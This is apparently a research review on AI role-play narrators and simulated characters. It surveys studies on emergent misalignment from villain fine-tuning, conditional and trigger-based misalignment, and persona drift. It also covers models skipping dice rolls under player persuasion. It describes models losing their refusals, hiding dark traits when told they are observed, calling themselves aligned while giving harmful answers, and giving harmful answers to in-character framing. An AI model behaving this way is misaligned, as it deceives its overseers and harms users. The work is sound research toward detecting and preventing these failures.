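Research on simulated customers offers a better standard because it compares simulations with the results when real people did the same tasks. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), customer-service agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with human customers and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated ones, who volunteered information and never got properly frustrated. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) goes further by checking whether the same interactions fail with simulated and real users, and for the same reasons. It also notes that giving a simulated user a persona can make its behavior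 more realistic but its outcomes less accurate. A role-played guard could likewise sound convincing and still be too easy to get past.

If a game's rules fix the odds of success, a model can be tested against those odds instead of human outcomes. Suppose walking along the platform should always succeed, grabbing the ladder should succeed 60% of the time and leaping the train should never succeed. A model that let each action succeed 53% of the time would have the right average but the wrong rate for all three. The test therefore has to report each difficulty separately. Measuring the ladder's success rate to within five percentage points takes about 370 attempts.

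Researchers could test whether the mix of examples matters by fine-tuning one copy of a model on failures alone and another on the same number of examples mixed in the right proportions. A third copy would get only a strict prompt. All three would play new scenes by writers who did not contribute to the training data, and the researchers could also check the same copies for damage to safety behaviour.

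Characters need a different check. Each scene would have two versions, one in which the guard has a reason to refuse and one in which he doesn't, and he should refuse less often in the second. Judges who took no part in the training would rate whether he gave in to the right things.

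## What else changes when a model is trained on hostile characters?

Training a model to play villains can make it refuse fewer harmful requests, and training it to treat users with malice can affect its answers to unrelated questions. Nobody seems to have tested whether either effect occurs when a model is trained to impose realistic consequences, such as breaking the detective's leg, or to play a patient who resists advice.

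Yi and colleagues found that ordinary models play villains less faithfully than heroes, which gives developers a reason to train on villains. This training could teach the model to play a hostile character only when asked, or it could make the model more hostile everywhere, including to someone who wants help with a tax form. Researchers call this kind of broad shift emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code, leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated areas.

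### Harsh outcomes, resistant people and malicious characters

Three kinds of training data are easy to confuse:

- **Harsh outcomes:** a neutral narrator reports that the detective missed the ladder and broke his leg.
- **Resistant people:** a patient changes the subject, or a guard turns down a bribe because he nearly lost his job over one. They have ordinary reasons and don't want to hurt anyone.
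- **Malicious characters:** a villain deceives the detective, threatens him and enjoys it.

Wayfarer's adventures consist largely of harsh outcomes, though some presumably contain villains too. Liu and colleagues' counselling clients are resistant. A model can learn to write harsh outcomes and resistant clients without producing cruel threats or dangerous advice, so there is less reason to expect this training to weaken its safety behaviour. This is an inference, because the direct evidence covers only malicious characters, malicious assistants and bad advice.

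### Villains and refusals

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, fine-tuned 95 copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, each on a different character. The original model refused 98.5% of a standard set of 520 harmful requests. The copies refused 74.8% on average, and villains did the most damage:

| Character | Harmful requests refused | Training examples flagged as risky |
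|---|---|---|
| Freddy Krueger, a horror-film killer | 23.5% | 40.4% |
| Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast* | 44.7% | 41.3% |
| Stephen Hawking | 88.9% | 19.7% |
| Queen Catherine | 94.0% | 27.2% |

Even the copy trained on Stephen Hawking refused less often than the original model, so fine-tuning on a harmless character does some damage too. Because each copy learned only one character, these figures can't show whether a copy trained on a villain was answering in character or had become less safe in general.

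The last column comes from the remedy that Zhao and colleagues propose, which looks for the training examples most likely to weaken safety. It gives each reply *y* to a message *x* two scores:

*s*(role) = log [*p*(*y* | *x*, character) / *p*(*y* | *x*)]

*s*(unsafe) = log [*p*(*y* | *x*, character and unsafe instructions) / *p*(*y* | *x*)]

All the probabilities come from the original model with different prompts. The method flags a reply if its unsafe score is higher than its role score. Both scores divide by the same probability, so a reply is flagged when unsafe instructions make it more likely than the character description does by itself. For Gaston, the flagged replies tended to be the more abrasive and exaggerated ones.

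The model still trains on the flagged replies, but the method adds a penalty if its predictions on them move away from the original model's. In tests on ten characters, this restored between 56% and 82% of the lost refusals:

| Model | Refusals before training | After ordinary fine-tuning | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
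| Gemma-2-9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |

Most of the benefit seems to come from the penalty itself. When Zhao and colleagues applied it to randomly chosen examples on Llama, refusals still rose to 82.9%, and this rise was about 70% of the full improvement. Role-playing scores fell slightly.

With the flagged examples, the role-playing scores were about as high as after ordinary fine-tuning. But those scores measure how closely the wording matches reference replies, not whether Gaston is still menacing. The penalty applies to the abrasive lines that may make him menacing.

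### The price of a faithful villain

In *The Rise of Darkness*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of villains more directly. They classed 21 of the same 95 characters as villains and trained Llama-3-8B on mixtures with 0% to 50% villain dialogue. As that share rose, the model got steadily worse at avoiding offensive and biased answers, but better at matching characters' knowledge, style and hostile social behaviour. Most of these results come from multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how the model would behave in a long scene.

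One of the two studies measures refusals of harmful requests, and the other measures offensiveness. A model shouldn't have to refuse fewer harmful requests to play villains well, because a villain can poison the detective without the model telling the player how to make poison. Offensiveness is harder to avoid, because a villain who never insults or threatens anyone is unconvincing.

To balance safety with staying in role, Tang and colleagues score every training reply on each, using two separate reward models. They put both scores in the training text before the reply. The trained model then predicts suitable scores for each new situation and writes a reply to match them, so it can answer some questions more cautiously than others.

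An optional second step adds examples in which the user's question closely matches the villain's story, as when a user asks a poisoner about poison. An answer faithful to the character is most likely to be dangerous in these cases. The model writes 20 replies to each question, and Tang and colleagues keep only those that score well on safety.

They tested both versions on Llama and on Mistral Nemo, the base model that Latitude used for Wayfarer. Higher scores are better, and "villain behaviour" measures how well the model captures a villain's social responses:

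| Model and training | Role-playing overall | Villain behaviour | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.593 | 0.344 | 0.550 |
| Llama, predicted scores | 0.618 | 0.396 | 0.594 |
| Llama, with extra safe examples | 0.633 | 0.376 | 0.649 |
| Nemo, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.673 | 0.543 | 0.645 |
| Nemo, predicted scores | 0.711 | 0.551 | 0.680 |
| Nemo, with extra safe examples | 0.644 | 0.503 | 0.722 |

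Predicting the scores improved all three measures on both models. The extra examples made both models even safer, but left Nemo worse at playing villains than ordinary fine-tuning had. In a sample conversation from the Llama version, the Joker says that he never targets innocent lives for fun. Tang and colleagues present this as the model adapting to a harmful topic. To a developer who trained on villains to stop the model from softening them, it looks more like the model is softening them again.

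Both experiments used small models that are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated either one on a current model. Later studies use newer or larger models but train them on different material.

### Evil assistants and unrelated questions

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that trained malice can spread. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each area. GPT-5 wrote the answers in the voice of an assistant that was evil, sycophantic or hallucinating (confidently making things up). The evil answers were not part of a story, so the models trained on them learned to be malicious to the user instead of to a character.

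Models trained to show a trait in one area showed it in the others too. The evil models also expressed explicit malice in response to a range of unrelated prompts, while models trained on incorrect advice almost never did. The evil models kept nearly all of their general knowledge, so a loss of ability doesn't explain their behavior.

Sycophancy and fabrication carried over more strongly than evil did, although scores for different traits may not be comparable. The result is a reason to worry about friendly characters too. Training on a fawning sidekick could conceivably make a model more lenient elsewhere.

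The comparison with incorrect advice depends on what counts as misaligned. Su and colleagues counted only answers that showed clear intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or plainly unethical acts, so answers that were merely wrong did not count. The bad-advice questions came from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which found that training on bad advice caused broad misalignment in GPT-4o. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained the same Llama model on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, and 23% to 27% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Training on the evil character may therefore cause more misalignment than training on bad advice, but bad advice can cause it too.

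Su and colleagues also tried to make the malice appear only when a marker was present. They trained models on 500 questions with the marker, paired with evil answers, and 500 without it, paired with normal answers. When the marker was absent, the models showed almost none of the trait and still refused at least 92% of harmful requests. This is encouraging for role-play, where a villain's name in the prompt could serve as the marker.

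When Su and colleagues framed harmful requests to suit the trained character, the models trained without a marker gave usable harmful answers 45% to 81% of the time, compared with at most 1% before training.

### Does a story contain the hostility?

Some evidence suggests that a model trained on stories about villains does not necessarily adopt their behaviour. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text related to misaligned behaviour and found many narratives about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on the same content did after a model had rewritten it as instructions and replies.

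The difference could come from the chat format or from the way models write. Either would be a problem for role-play developers, whose training data is often model-written text in a chat format, as Wayfarer's adventures are.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) used training that is closer to a narrator's job. It fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people, each written in reply to a user's request. In some, a helpful character is insulted and starts giving subtly harmful advice. With 100 of these stories in the data, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of ordinary conversations in which the user turned rude, and never when the user stayed polite. When the training stories contained no sabotage, the rate with rude users was 0.9%.

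So a narrator can pick up behaviour from the characters it describes. In another experiment, on Kimi-K2.6, helpful characters and dismissive ones each had a harmless quirk, such as talking about bees when someone told them not to do something. The model copied the helpful characters' quirk about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' quirk about 10% of the time. It seems to learn most from characters who resemble an assistant.

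If harmful behaviour spreads in the same way, a guard who is rude from the start may be safer training material than a trusted guide who betrays the detective. Simulated patients would have less protection, because characters who asked for help passed on their quirk about 20% of the time, compared with 30% for those who gave it. The dismissive quirk also remained, and it became the more common one when a system prompt made the assistant dismissive.

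The stories were much more uniform than real training data, and in related tests on a base model the effect was substantially weaker when the stories were mixed with ordinary text. All of the stories also involved a person's behaviour, and none involved plain misfortune, such as a fall from a train, so we don't yet know whether training on harsh outcomes is safe.

### Playing a part or changing throughout

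Light training on a character may mostly teach a model to play the role rather than adopt the character's beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures such as Darwin, using 300 answers for each. They then had the model state one of the character's outdated beliefs and challenged that belief. The model maintained the belief only 14% of the time, often retracting it while still in character. A version with emergent misalignment from training on harmful medical advice maintained its false claims 56% of the time.

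The models' internal activity showed a similar difference. Sturgeon and colleagues used a probe, a simple classifier applied to that activity, to estimate how strongly a model represents a statement as true. On a scale where typical false statements score 0 and true ones score 1, character training raised the score of outdated beliefs by 0.05, while emergent misalignment raised the score of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28.

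More intensive character training reduced the gap. It taught the model a written description of the character's outlook, then trained it on the character's reflections about itself. This model defended the outdated beliefs 62% of the time, and the probe score rose by 0.12. A developer who trains harder to stop a villain from softening might therefore change more than how the model plays the role. But believing in an outdated theory of light is very different from wishing someone harm, and the comparison included no villain.

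Labelling a behaviour in the training prompt can help keep it from becoming a general habit. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, with a system prompt saying that it always speaks Spanish. Without that prompt, the finished model answered in English but often still used capitals. Because the prompt already accounted for the Spanish, training put less pressure on the model to use it by default. Similarly, training on harmful data caused less emergent misalignment when the prompt described malice.

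Role-play data can include such a label naturally by naming the villain in the system prompt of every villainous example. Nobody seems to have tested how well this works for fictional villains.

### What a safety check can miss

A model that behaves well in ordinary conversation may still turn hostile in a game. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to a set of standard questions. When they changed the road trip in one question about being bored to a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

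Adding good examples afterwards may also hide the problem without removing it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reported that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000, but their models still gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the original coding tasks. Labels had a similar weakness, because harmless prompts that looked like the training label could bring the behaviour back, even if they asked for the opposite.

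For a role-play model, the risk might arise in a children's adventure whose prompt has the same layout as the villain training examples. A developer should therefore test both kind characters in the game's format and the model's answers in plain chat.

Asking a model about itself is a poor substitute for testing its behavior. *ANCHOR* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-235B on 598 answers showing a dark personality. On a personality questionnaire, the fine-tuned model scored low on dark traits under normal conditions, but high when told the results were for internal use only. The original model, when prompted to play a dark personality, scored high in both conditions. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) likewise found that some misaligned models produce harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned.

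Harmful training can also make a model worse at playing characters. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had GPT-4o answer a questionnaire about moral values as 100 different people. Before fine-tuning, 19% of its answers were at either end of the six-point scale. The share rose to 73% after training on insecure code and 48% after training on secure code, so part of the increase came from fine-tuning itself. The model also gave less consistent answers when it played the same person again.

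Training on villains might not have this effect, since the harmful data here was code and, in further tests on other models, bad advice. If it does, a guard who should be slightly suspicious could become either friendly or hostile, and might switch between the two when the player reloads the scene.

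## Do the fixes last through a long session?

Instructions in a system prompt lose their effect over dozens of turns, and the character drifts back towards the model's usual manner even when the user never argues. Reminders slow this drift but don't stop it. Fine-tuned behaviour seems to last better, but few studies have tested it. All of this evidence concerns how characters talk and behave, and no published study appears to have checked whether a game master calls for fewer rolls on turn 100 than on turn 5.

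### Why characters fade

Persona drift is the gradual loss of an assigned character's behaviour during a conversation. One proposed cause is that the system prompt loses influence as the conversation grows. To choose each new token, a model gives every earlier token a weight, through a mechanism called attention. The weight of token *i* is

*a*ᵢ = e^(*s*ᵢ) / Σ e^(*s*ⱼ)

where *s*ᵢ is the model's score for that token's relevance and the sum runs over all the tokens so far. The weights add up to one, so each new message takes some weight away from the prompt. Suppose a 200-token prompt describes a stubborn guard, and each of its tokens gets ten times the weight of a token in the conversation. After 200 tokens of conversation, the prompt has 91% of the total weight. After 10,000 tokens, it has 17%. Real models compute many sets of weights in parallel, and some of these may stay focused on the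 prompt, so the example shows only the direction of the effect.

Models may also imitate their own earlier replies. A language model continues the text in its context, and in a long session much of that text is its own. If a guard chats pleasantly once, the model may keep writing him that way.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns on controversial topics. The debates began alike, but each model's replies moved towards its own pattern, whatever the topic. When two different models debated, each shifted the other's style, though not equally. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. If human users influence models in a similar way, a courteous trainee could soften a hostile patient even when the patient has no reason to soften. The debate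 results fit self-imitation, but trained habits could also produce them, and the study doesn't separate the two.

The other suspected cause is the model's trained habit of being polite and helpful, which may return as the prompt's influence weakens. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a system that supplies the persona as a fixed list of numbers. Replies increasingly reverted to the base model's generic habits as the dialogue grew longer.

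The closest evidence on whether harshness fades comes from *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, in which Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) replayed 100 scripts of 100 user messages each to three models. Each model answered every script with no special instructions, with instructions to be sarcastic, and with instructions to be cold and impersonal. The user messages were fixed, so they couldn't react to the model's rudeness or ask it to stop. The sarcastic personas still became less adversarial over the conversation, though the change was smallest in Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the cold ones became warmer. These personas were assistants with an unfriendly style, not characters in a story, but a character such as a hostile patient also has to stay hostile through a long session.

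Some apparent drift is a software fault. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated a personal agent called Paul, built on Claude Opus 4.5, that began referring to Paul as if Paul were someone else. The software had kept the conversation history but sent Paul's description to the model only on the first turn. When Fraile Navarro recreated the fault, 37 of 40 sessions went wrong in some way, compared with none of 20 when the software sent the description on every turn.

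The experiment is also evidence against a simple version of the imitation theory. Before the test message, each session contained between 1 and 15 automated check-ins, which gave the agent little chance to act as Paul. Without the description, all ten sessions with one check-in failed, and so did all ten with fifteen. If check-ins gradually displaced the character, more of them should have caused more failures. Earlier replies could even help sustain the character, since after a conversation with a person in which the agent showed much of Paul's personality, it stayed in character on the next turn in all 20 sessions, even without the description. Fraile Navarro tested only one model, so others may behave differently.

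An operator should therefore check that the software sends the character's description every time before blaming the model. A normal-sounding conversation is weak evidence that the description is being sent. In a follow-up, Fraile Navarro asked agents who was talking. Only one of the 18 that had lost the description but gone back to chatting normally still answered as Paul, compared with all 17 that had kept it.

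### A student who stops showing symptoms

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways to repair drift in 1,200 conversations. In each, one model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day, and another played the friend, a sympathetic listener who asked short follow-up questions and had no reason to argue. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B took turns playing the student, whose prompt described either frequent or occasional symptoms.

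Each conversation had 28 turns, 14 from each speaker. After every four turns, four models rated the latest turns without seeing the student's description. They scored each of 18 ADHD symptoms from 0 to 3, for a maximum total of 54. Without any intervention, the average total fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so by the end the student showed few signs of ADHD.

Leins and colleagues tried three kinds of message to the model playing the student:

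- A reminder asked it, in two sentences, to remember the persona in its system prompt.
- A reinjection repeated the entire persona.
- A targeted correction addressed the specific lapse. A monitoring model compared the latest symptom ratings with the first ones, read the last four messages, and wrote two to four sentences about what the student should now show more or less of.

The software inserted each message only for the student's next reply and then removed it. On the fixed schedule, it did this after turns 8, 16 and 24. On the adaptive schedule, it did so whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points or more from its first value, with up to five chances per conversation. Each row of the table covers 200 conversations. A step is four turns.

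| Message | Schedule | First score | Last score | Later decline per step | Reduction in later decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | 2.39 | – |
| Reminder | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 1.86 | 22% |
| Reminder | Adaptive | 26.6 | 10.6 | 1.74 | 27% |
| Reinjection | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 1.56 | 35% |
| Reinjection | Adaptive | 26.2 | 12.9 | 1.47 | 38% |
| Targeted correction | Adaptive | 26.6 | 18.9 | 0.32 | 87% |

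All the methods slowed the decline without stopping it. The 87% reduction covers only the decline after turn 8, when the first message could take effect. Over the whole conversation, students with targeted corrections lost 7.7 points, about 61% less than the 19.9 points lost by students with no help. Most of that 7.7-point loss came before the first correction, so starting earlier might help, though Leins and colleagues didn't test that.

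Waiting for drift to appear gave no overall advantage over a fixed schedule, partly because scores fell so quickly that the trigger kept firing. The typical adaptive conversation received four reinjections or five reminders, compared with three on the fixed schedule. An adaptive system can also respond only after a lapse has happened.

A single message had only a brief effect. On the fixed schedule, scores fell by about five points over a step with no message and stayed roughly level over a step with one. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the steps without a message include the steep early fall. The last rating on this schedule came straight after a message, so its final scores in the table are probably a little too high.

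Reinjection did slightly better than the reminder overall. For students with only occasional symptoms, the reminders made no statistically significant difference, while reinjection and targeted corrections still helped. Leins and colleagues hypothesize that a pointer back to the system prompt may be enough to restore a vivid character but too vague for a subtle one. If so, a reminder may not be enough for a patient who is only slightly guarded.

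The evidence for targeted corrections is weaker because the monitoring model received ratings of the same 18 symptoms that determined the final score. Its corrections may have improved the student's questionnaire score without making the character more faithful in general. The method also combined several ingredients, including an extra model and a view of the recent conversation, and the study can't separate their effects.

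Some of the decline may also have been realistic. A student who has already told a friend about forgetting her homework may move on to something else. The raters saw only four turns at a time, so they would score her lower even if her character hadn't changed. Without ratings of real students in similar conversations, we can't tell how far the score should have fallen.

### Towards the assistant or away from it

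Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, followed characters for much longer. Seven models played eight fictional characters, including Gaston and the vampire Lestat, for more than 100 rounds. In some conversations the user interviewed the character about itself, and in others the user made ordinary requests, such as a recipe for shortbread or a plan for four days in Lyon.

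Luz de Araujo and colleagues cut each recorded conversation at ten points, from before the first message to the end, and asked the model the same test questions at each point. Characters lost their style, their knowledge of their own background and their consistency in both kinds of conversation, but faster when the user made ordinary requests. The loss was smaller in larger models but occurred even in the largest. The conversations all fitted within the models' context windows, so the character descriptions were still in the models' input.

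The characters' behavior reverted toward the model's default. Their personality scores moved closer to those of the same model with no character assigned. A program that looked for word patterns distinguishing a character from the default, such as "Gaston" together with "fights", found 41% fewer by the last round. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the effect of the description.

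The characters also became more cautious. At the start, Lestat answered a question about how to kill someone painfully, but after 102 rounds he refused. That is safer, but in the interviews the characters also refused harmless requests more often. By the end, a model playing Mary Sibley would no longer explain how to stage a massacre for a television show. A narrator with the same tendency might describe a crushed foot vividly in the first scene and avoid the subject in the fiftieth.

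*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) seems to report the opposite, because its models drifted away from the assistant persona. The researchers recorded the internal activity of three open models while they played 275 roles and while they behaved normally. The difference between the two averages is a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along it shows how much the model is operating as its usual assistant.

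They then ran conversations of up to 15 turns with no system prompt and another model as the user. The models stayed close to the assistant persona during coding and writing help, but moved well away from it when the user talked through emotional problems or asked philosophical questions about AI.

The two findings are compatible because the models started with different personas. Luz de Araujo and colleagues assigned a character, which faded during the conversation, while Lu and colleagues started with the assistant persona and found that models drifted away from it. Lu and colleagues also found that the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Practical requests moved models towards the assistant, whereas emotional disclosures and requests to write in a particular voice moved them away from it.

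This helps explain why the models drifted out of character faster when asked about shortbread than when interviewed. It can't be the whole explanation, because they also drifted in the interviews, where every message invited them to stay in role. Something that builds up over the conversation, such as dilution or imitation, probably also contributes.

Lu and colleagues found that an angel and a demon lie at a similar distance from the assistant character. A model playing a patient could therefore stop sounding like an assistant and still be nothing like the person in the prompt.

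If the latest message matters this much in role-play too, the user's phrasing could affect how quickly the model slips out of character, though nobody has tested this. "I crouch behind the wagon and whisper to the guard" continues the scene, while "List my options for crossing the yard" is a practical request. If a player mostly asks for lists and summaries, the model might revert to a helpful assistant sooner and become a more lenient game master.

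Developers who can access a model's internals have another option. Lu and colleagues kept models near the assistant with a method called activation capping, which changes the model's internal state *h* at certain layers:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *v* is the Assistant Axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the state's position along it, and *τ* is the lowest position allowed. For example, if *v* has length one, *τ* is 5 and the state is at 2, the formula adds 3*v* to bring the state up to 5. A state already above 5 stays as it is. The method cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that used a persona to get around safety training, without lowering scores on tests of ability.

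Unchanged, this method could make a villain milder, because it pushes the model towards the assistant persona. Replacing "min" with "max" in the formula sets an upper limit instead, which might stop a villain from sliding back into helpfulness. Lu and colleagues mention the reversed formula but did not use it to preserve characters. The reversed formula might also weaken the safety behaviour that the original protects.

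### Does training last longer?

A model's weights don't change as a conversation gets longer, so a habit of resisting learned in fine-tuning should depend less on an instruction given much earlier. Two studies support this, though neither involves dice or difficult patients who react to good interviewing.

Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, trained three large open models to play the participants in real court hearings, school board meetings and council sessions, using transcripts of those meetings. They then simulated whole meetings and had a classifier guess each speaker from the words alone. If a simulated judge gradually comes to sound like other speakers, the classifier is less accurate in the last tenth of the meeting than in the first.

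On a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy drifted up or down during the simulations by an average of 0.128 before fine-tuning and 0.080 after it. Fine-tuning reduced the drift in 12 of 18 comparisons. The clearest case was the court hearings, where one prompted model's accuracy dropped by 0.383 during the simulation, but by only 0.034 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning slightly increased the average drift for Llama, which had drifted little to begin with.

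The trained behaviour also depended less on the prompt. When Merrill and Srivastava removed the system prompt, 34% of the best fine-tuned models' lines still passed as the intended speaker's. For untrained models, the figure was 29% to 32% with the full prompt and 8% to 9% without it.

After fine-tuning, speakers often became easier to recognise as the meeting went on. Merrill and Srivastava think this is because the training examples all included earlier dialogue, so the middle of a meeting resembled them more than its opening did. If they are right, the format of the training data affects the point in a conversation at which a model performs best. That is a concern for Wayfarer, which Latitude says it trained only on single-turn data.

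Although these meetings were long, the models saw only the last 1,024 tokens of the discussion at a time, or several hundred words. The system prompt's share of the text therefore stopped shrinking early on, but prompted speakers still became harder to recognise. This suggests that dilution isn't the only cause of drift. The short window also means the study can't show how well fine-tuning resists drift over a history of 50,000 tokens.

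Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, trained directly against drift. They were concerned that simulated patients tend to be "instantly cured", going from depressed to thriving after a few turns of therapy. Their main measure is

*C* = (1/*T*) Σ *J*(*P*, *r*ₜ)

where *T* is the number of lines the character speaks and *J* is 1 if a judge model finds that line *r*ₜ fits the description *P*, and 0 if not. A patient who fits the description in 45 of 60 lines scores 0.75.

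Abdulhai and colleagues used this judgement as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model, a small version of Llama, held whole conversations, and each line was scored in the context of the conversation so far. Consistency rose by 37.6% for patients, 20.6% for students and 58.5% for partners in casual conversation, all larger gains than supervised fine-tuning produced. Abdulhai and colleagues also report that consistency stayed high as conversations grew from 10 to 60 lines.

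This is the most direct evidence that training can keep a character consistent over time, but a model can earn the reward by never changing how the character behaves. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes of tone or opinion. A simulated patient trained this way might, unrealistically, stay just as guarded after an hour of excellent listening.

The judge can also be too literal. One simulated patient, Alex, has severe imposter syndrome and attributes his success to luck. When Alex said he felt that one wrong move would bring everything crashing down, the judge marked the line as inconsistent because his description mentioned luck but not fear of disaster. Most people would find the line in character. A model rewarded by this judge could learn to keep repeating the symptoms listed in its description.

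A better reward for consequences would compare each line with how the character should be behaving by that point in the story. For example, the patient should be more open than at the start if the trainee has earned some trust, and less open if the trainee has just been dismissive. Trust scores like those in PatientAct could indicate how open the patient should be at each point.

### What would fade in a game

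Applying these results to consequences is an inference. A die roll made by a program is as fair on turn 100 as on turn 1, because it doesn't depend on the model's attention. A broken leg also stays in the game's stored record however long the conversation gets. But the model still chooses which actions need a roll and how to describe the result, and those choices may get worse as the session goes on.

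Suppose a roll for a risky action has a 35% chance of success, and early in the session the model lets 5% of risky actions succeed without a roll. The player succeeds about 38% of the time. If the share of skipped rolls drifts up to 30%, the player succeeds nearly 55% of the time, although the odds on each roll haven't changed.

The description of an injury could fade in the same way. Early on, the narrator might have the detective drag his broken leg and cry out on the stairs. Forty turns later he might only limp, and later still take the stairs two at a time, even though the record still lists the fracture.

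A researcher could test this fairly easily by cutting up conversations the way Luz de Araujo and colleagues did. They could record some long games, cut each one at turns 5, 50 and 100, and add the same risky action after every cut. The action would have to make sense at all three points, and the detective would need to be in the same condition each time. About 200 attempts per point would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in skipped rolls from 10% to 20%.

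In the meantime, an operator could have the software repeat the rule about rolls and the detective's current injuries just before each reply, where they are hardest to overlook. If the narrator has already stopped letting attempts fail, the study by Leins and colleagues suggests naming the lapse. A monitoring model could compare the last few rulings with the rules and write a message like this one, which the narrator would see only for its next reply:

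> In your last eight rulings, three risky actions succeeded without a roll: climbing the signal mast, forcing the office lock and slipping past the guard. The one failed roll had no consequence. If the next action could go either way and failure would matter, ask for a roll and stop there. The detective's leg is still broken, so he cannot run. Routine actions should still succeed.

The last sentence is meant to prevent false checks, since a narrator that has just been corrected may start requiring rolls for everything. The message also doesn't order the next attempt to fail, because that would replace leniency with rigged outcomes. This wording is an untested illustration.

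The monitor should check for skipped rolls and missing consequences, not runs of successes. A player who succeeds 60% of the time has about an 8% chance of succeeding five times in a row, so a monitor that treated such a run as drift would punish the player for being lucky. The monitor could run every few turns, since waiting for a large lapse gave no overall advantage in the ADHD conversations. When it finds nothing wrong, the software can just repeat the rule.

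## Can a player argue the model out of a bad outcome?

A player often can. In the main benchmark of game rulings, models skipped a required dice roll nearly five times as often when the player added an irrelevant reason why the action would work. Narrators also contradict their own stories when a difficult player keeps pressuring them. But no published study appears to have tracked whether injuries get milder or refusals get weaker as a player keeps objecting.

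Characters can drift even when nobody argues with them. Pushback is different because the user is trying to avoid a bad outcome or get it withdrawn. Suppose the detective tries to grab the ladder of a moving wagon. The player can push back in four ways:

- **Persuasive wording** comes before the ruling. The player writes that the detective grew up around trains, so he catches the ladder easily.
- **A protest** comes after it. The detective has fallen and broken his leg, and the player insists that the wagon was barely moving.
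- **A complaint outside the fiction** is about the game itself. The player says that it is unfair, or too upsetting to continue.
- **Retry and edit buttons** replace the text, so the player doesn't have to persuade the model of anything.

Sometimes the player is right to object. If the narrator said two turns ago that the wagon had stopped, a player who points this out is correcting a mistake, and a game master who ignores the correction is being too harsh. A method for making the model resist pushback therefore also has to let it accept valid objections.

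### Talking past the dice

The benchmark by Chen and colleagues measures the effect of persuasive wording in *Call of Cthulhu*, a tabletop horror game about investigators. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each wrote 1,792 samples. Of the 5,376 samples, 4,608 involve an action that needs a dice roll and 768 involve a routine action. Two people who knew the game well reviewed every sample, and a third checked a tenth of them.

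Each scene starts with a statement of the facts, such as a wide gap between a rain-soaked roof and a teahouse balcony. The player then describes the same action in one of four ways:

- **Neutral:** the player takes a run-up and tries to jump.
- **Omitted risk:** "I successfully run and leap across the gap to the balcony."
- **Claimed expertise:** as an imperial scout used to rooftop chases, the player can easily clear the gap.
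- **Irrelevant reasoning:** the rain creates surface tension, and the resulting friction will propel the player twice as far.

Chen and colleagues gave 22 models the same strict prompt, which told them to roll only for meaningful risk and to treat the stated facts as objective reality. The table shows how often models skipped a required roll, as a percentage.

| Model | Neutral | Omitted risk | Claimed expertise | Irrelevant reasoning | All wordings |
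|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.33 | 14.32 | 19.01 | 43.14 | 21.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.69 | 6.08 | 5.21 | 19.53 | 8.38 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.69 | 1.91 | 18.92 | 11.28 | 8.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.87 | 3.30 | 0.87 | 9.42 | 3.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.69 | 2.00 | 5.64 | 3.04 | 2.84 |
| Average of all 22 | 3.63 | 6.78 | 9.58 | 17.05 | 9.26 |

The average rate of false checks was only 0.08%, or about 14 unnecessary rolls in nearly 16,900 rulings on routine actions.

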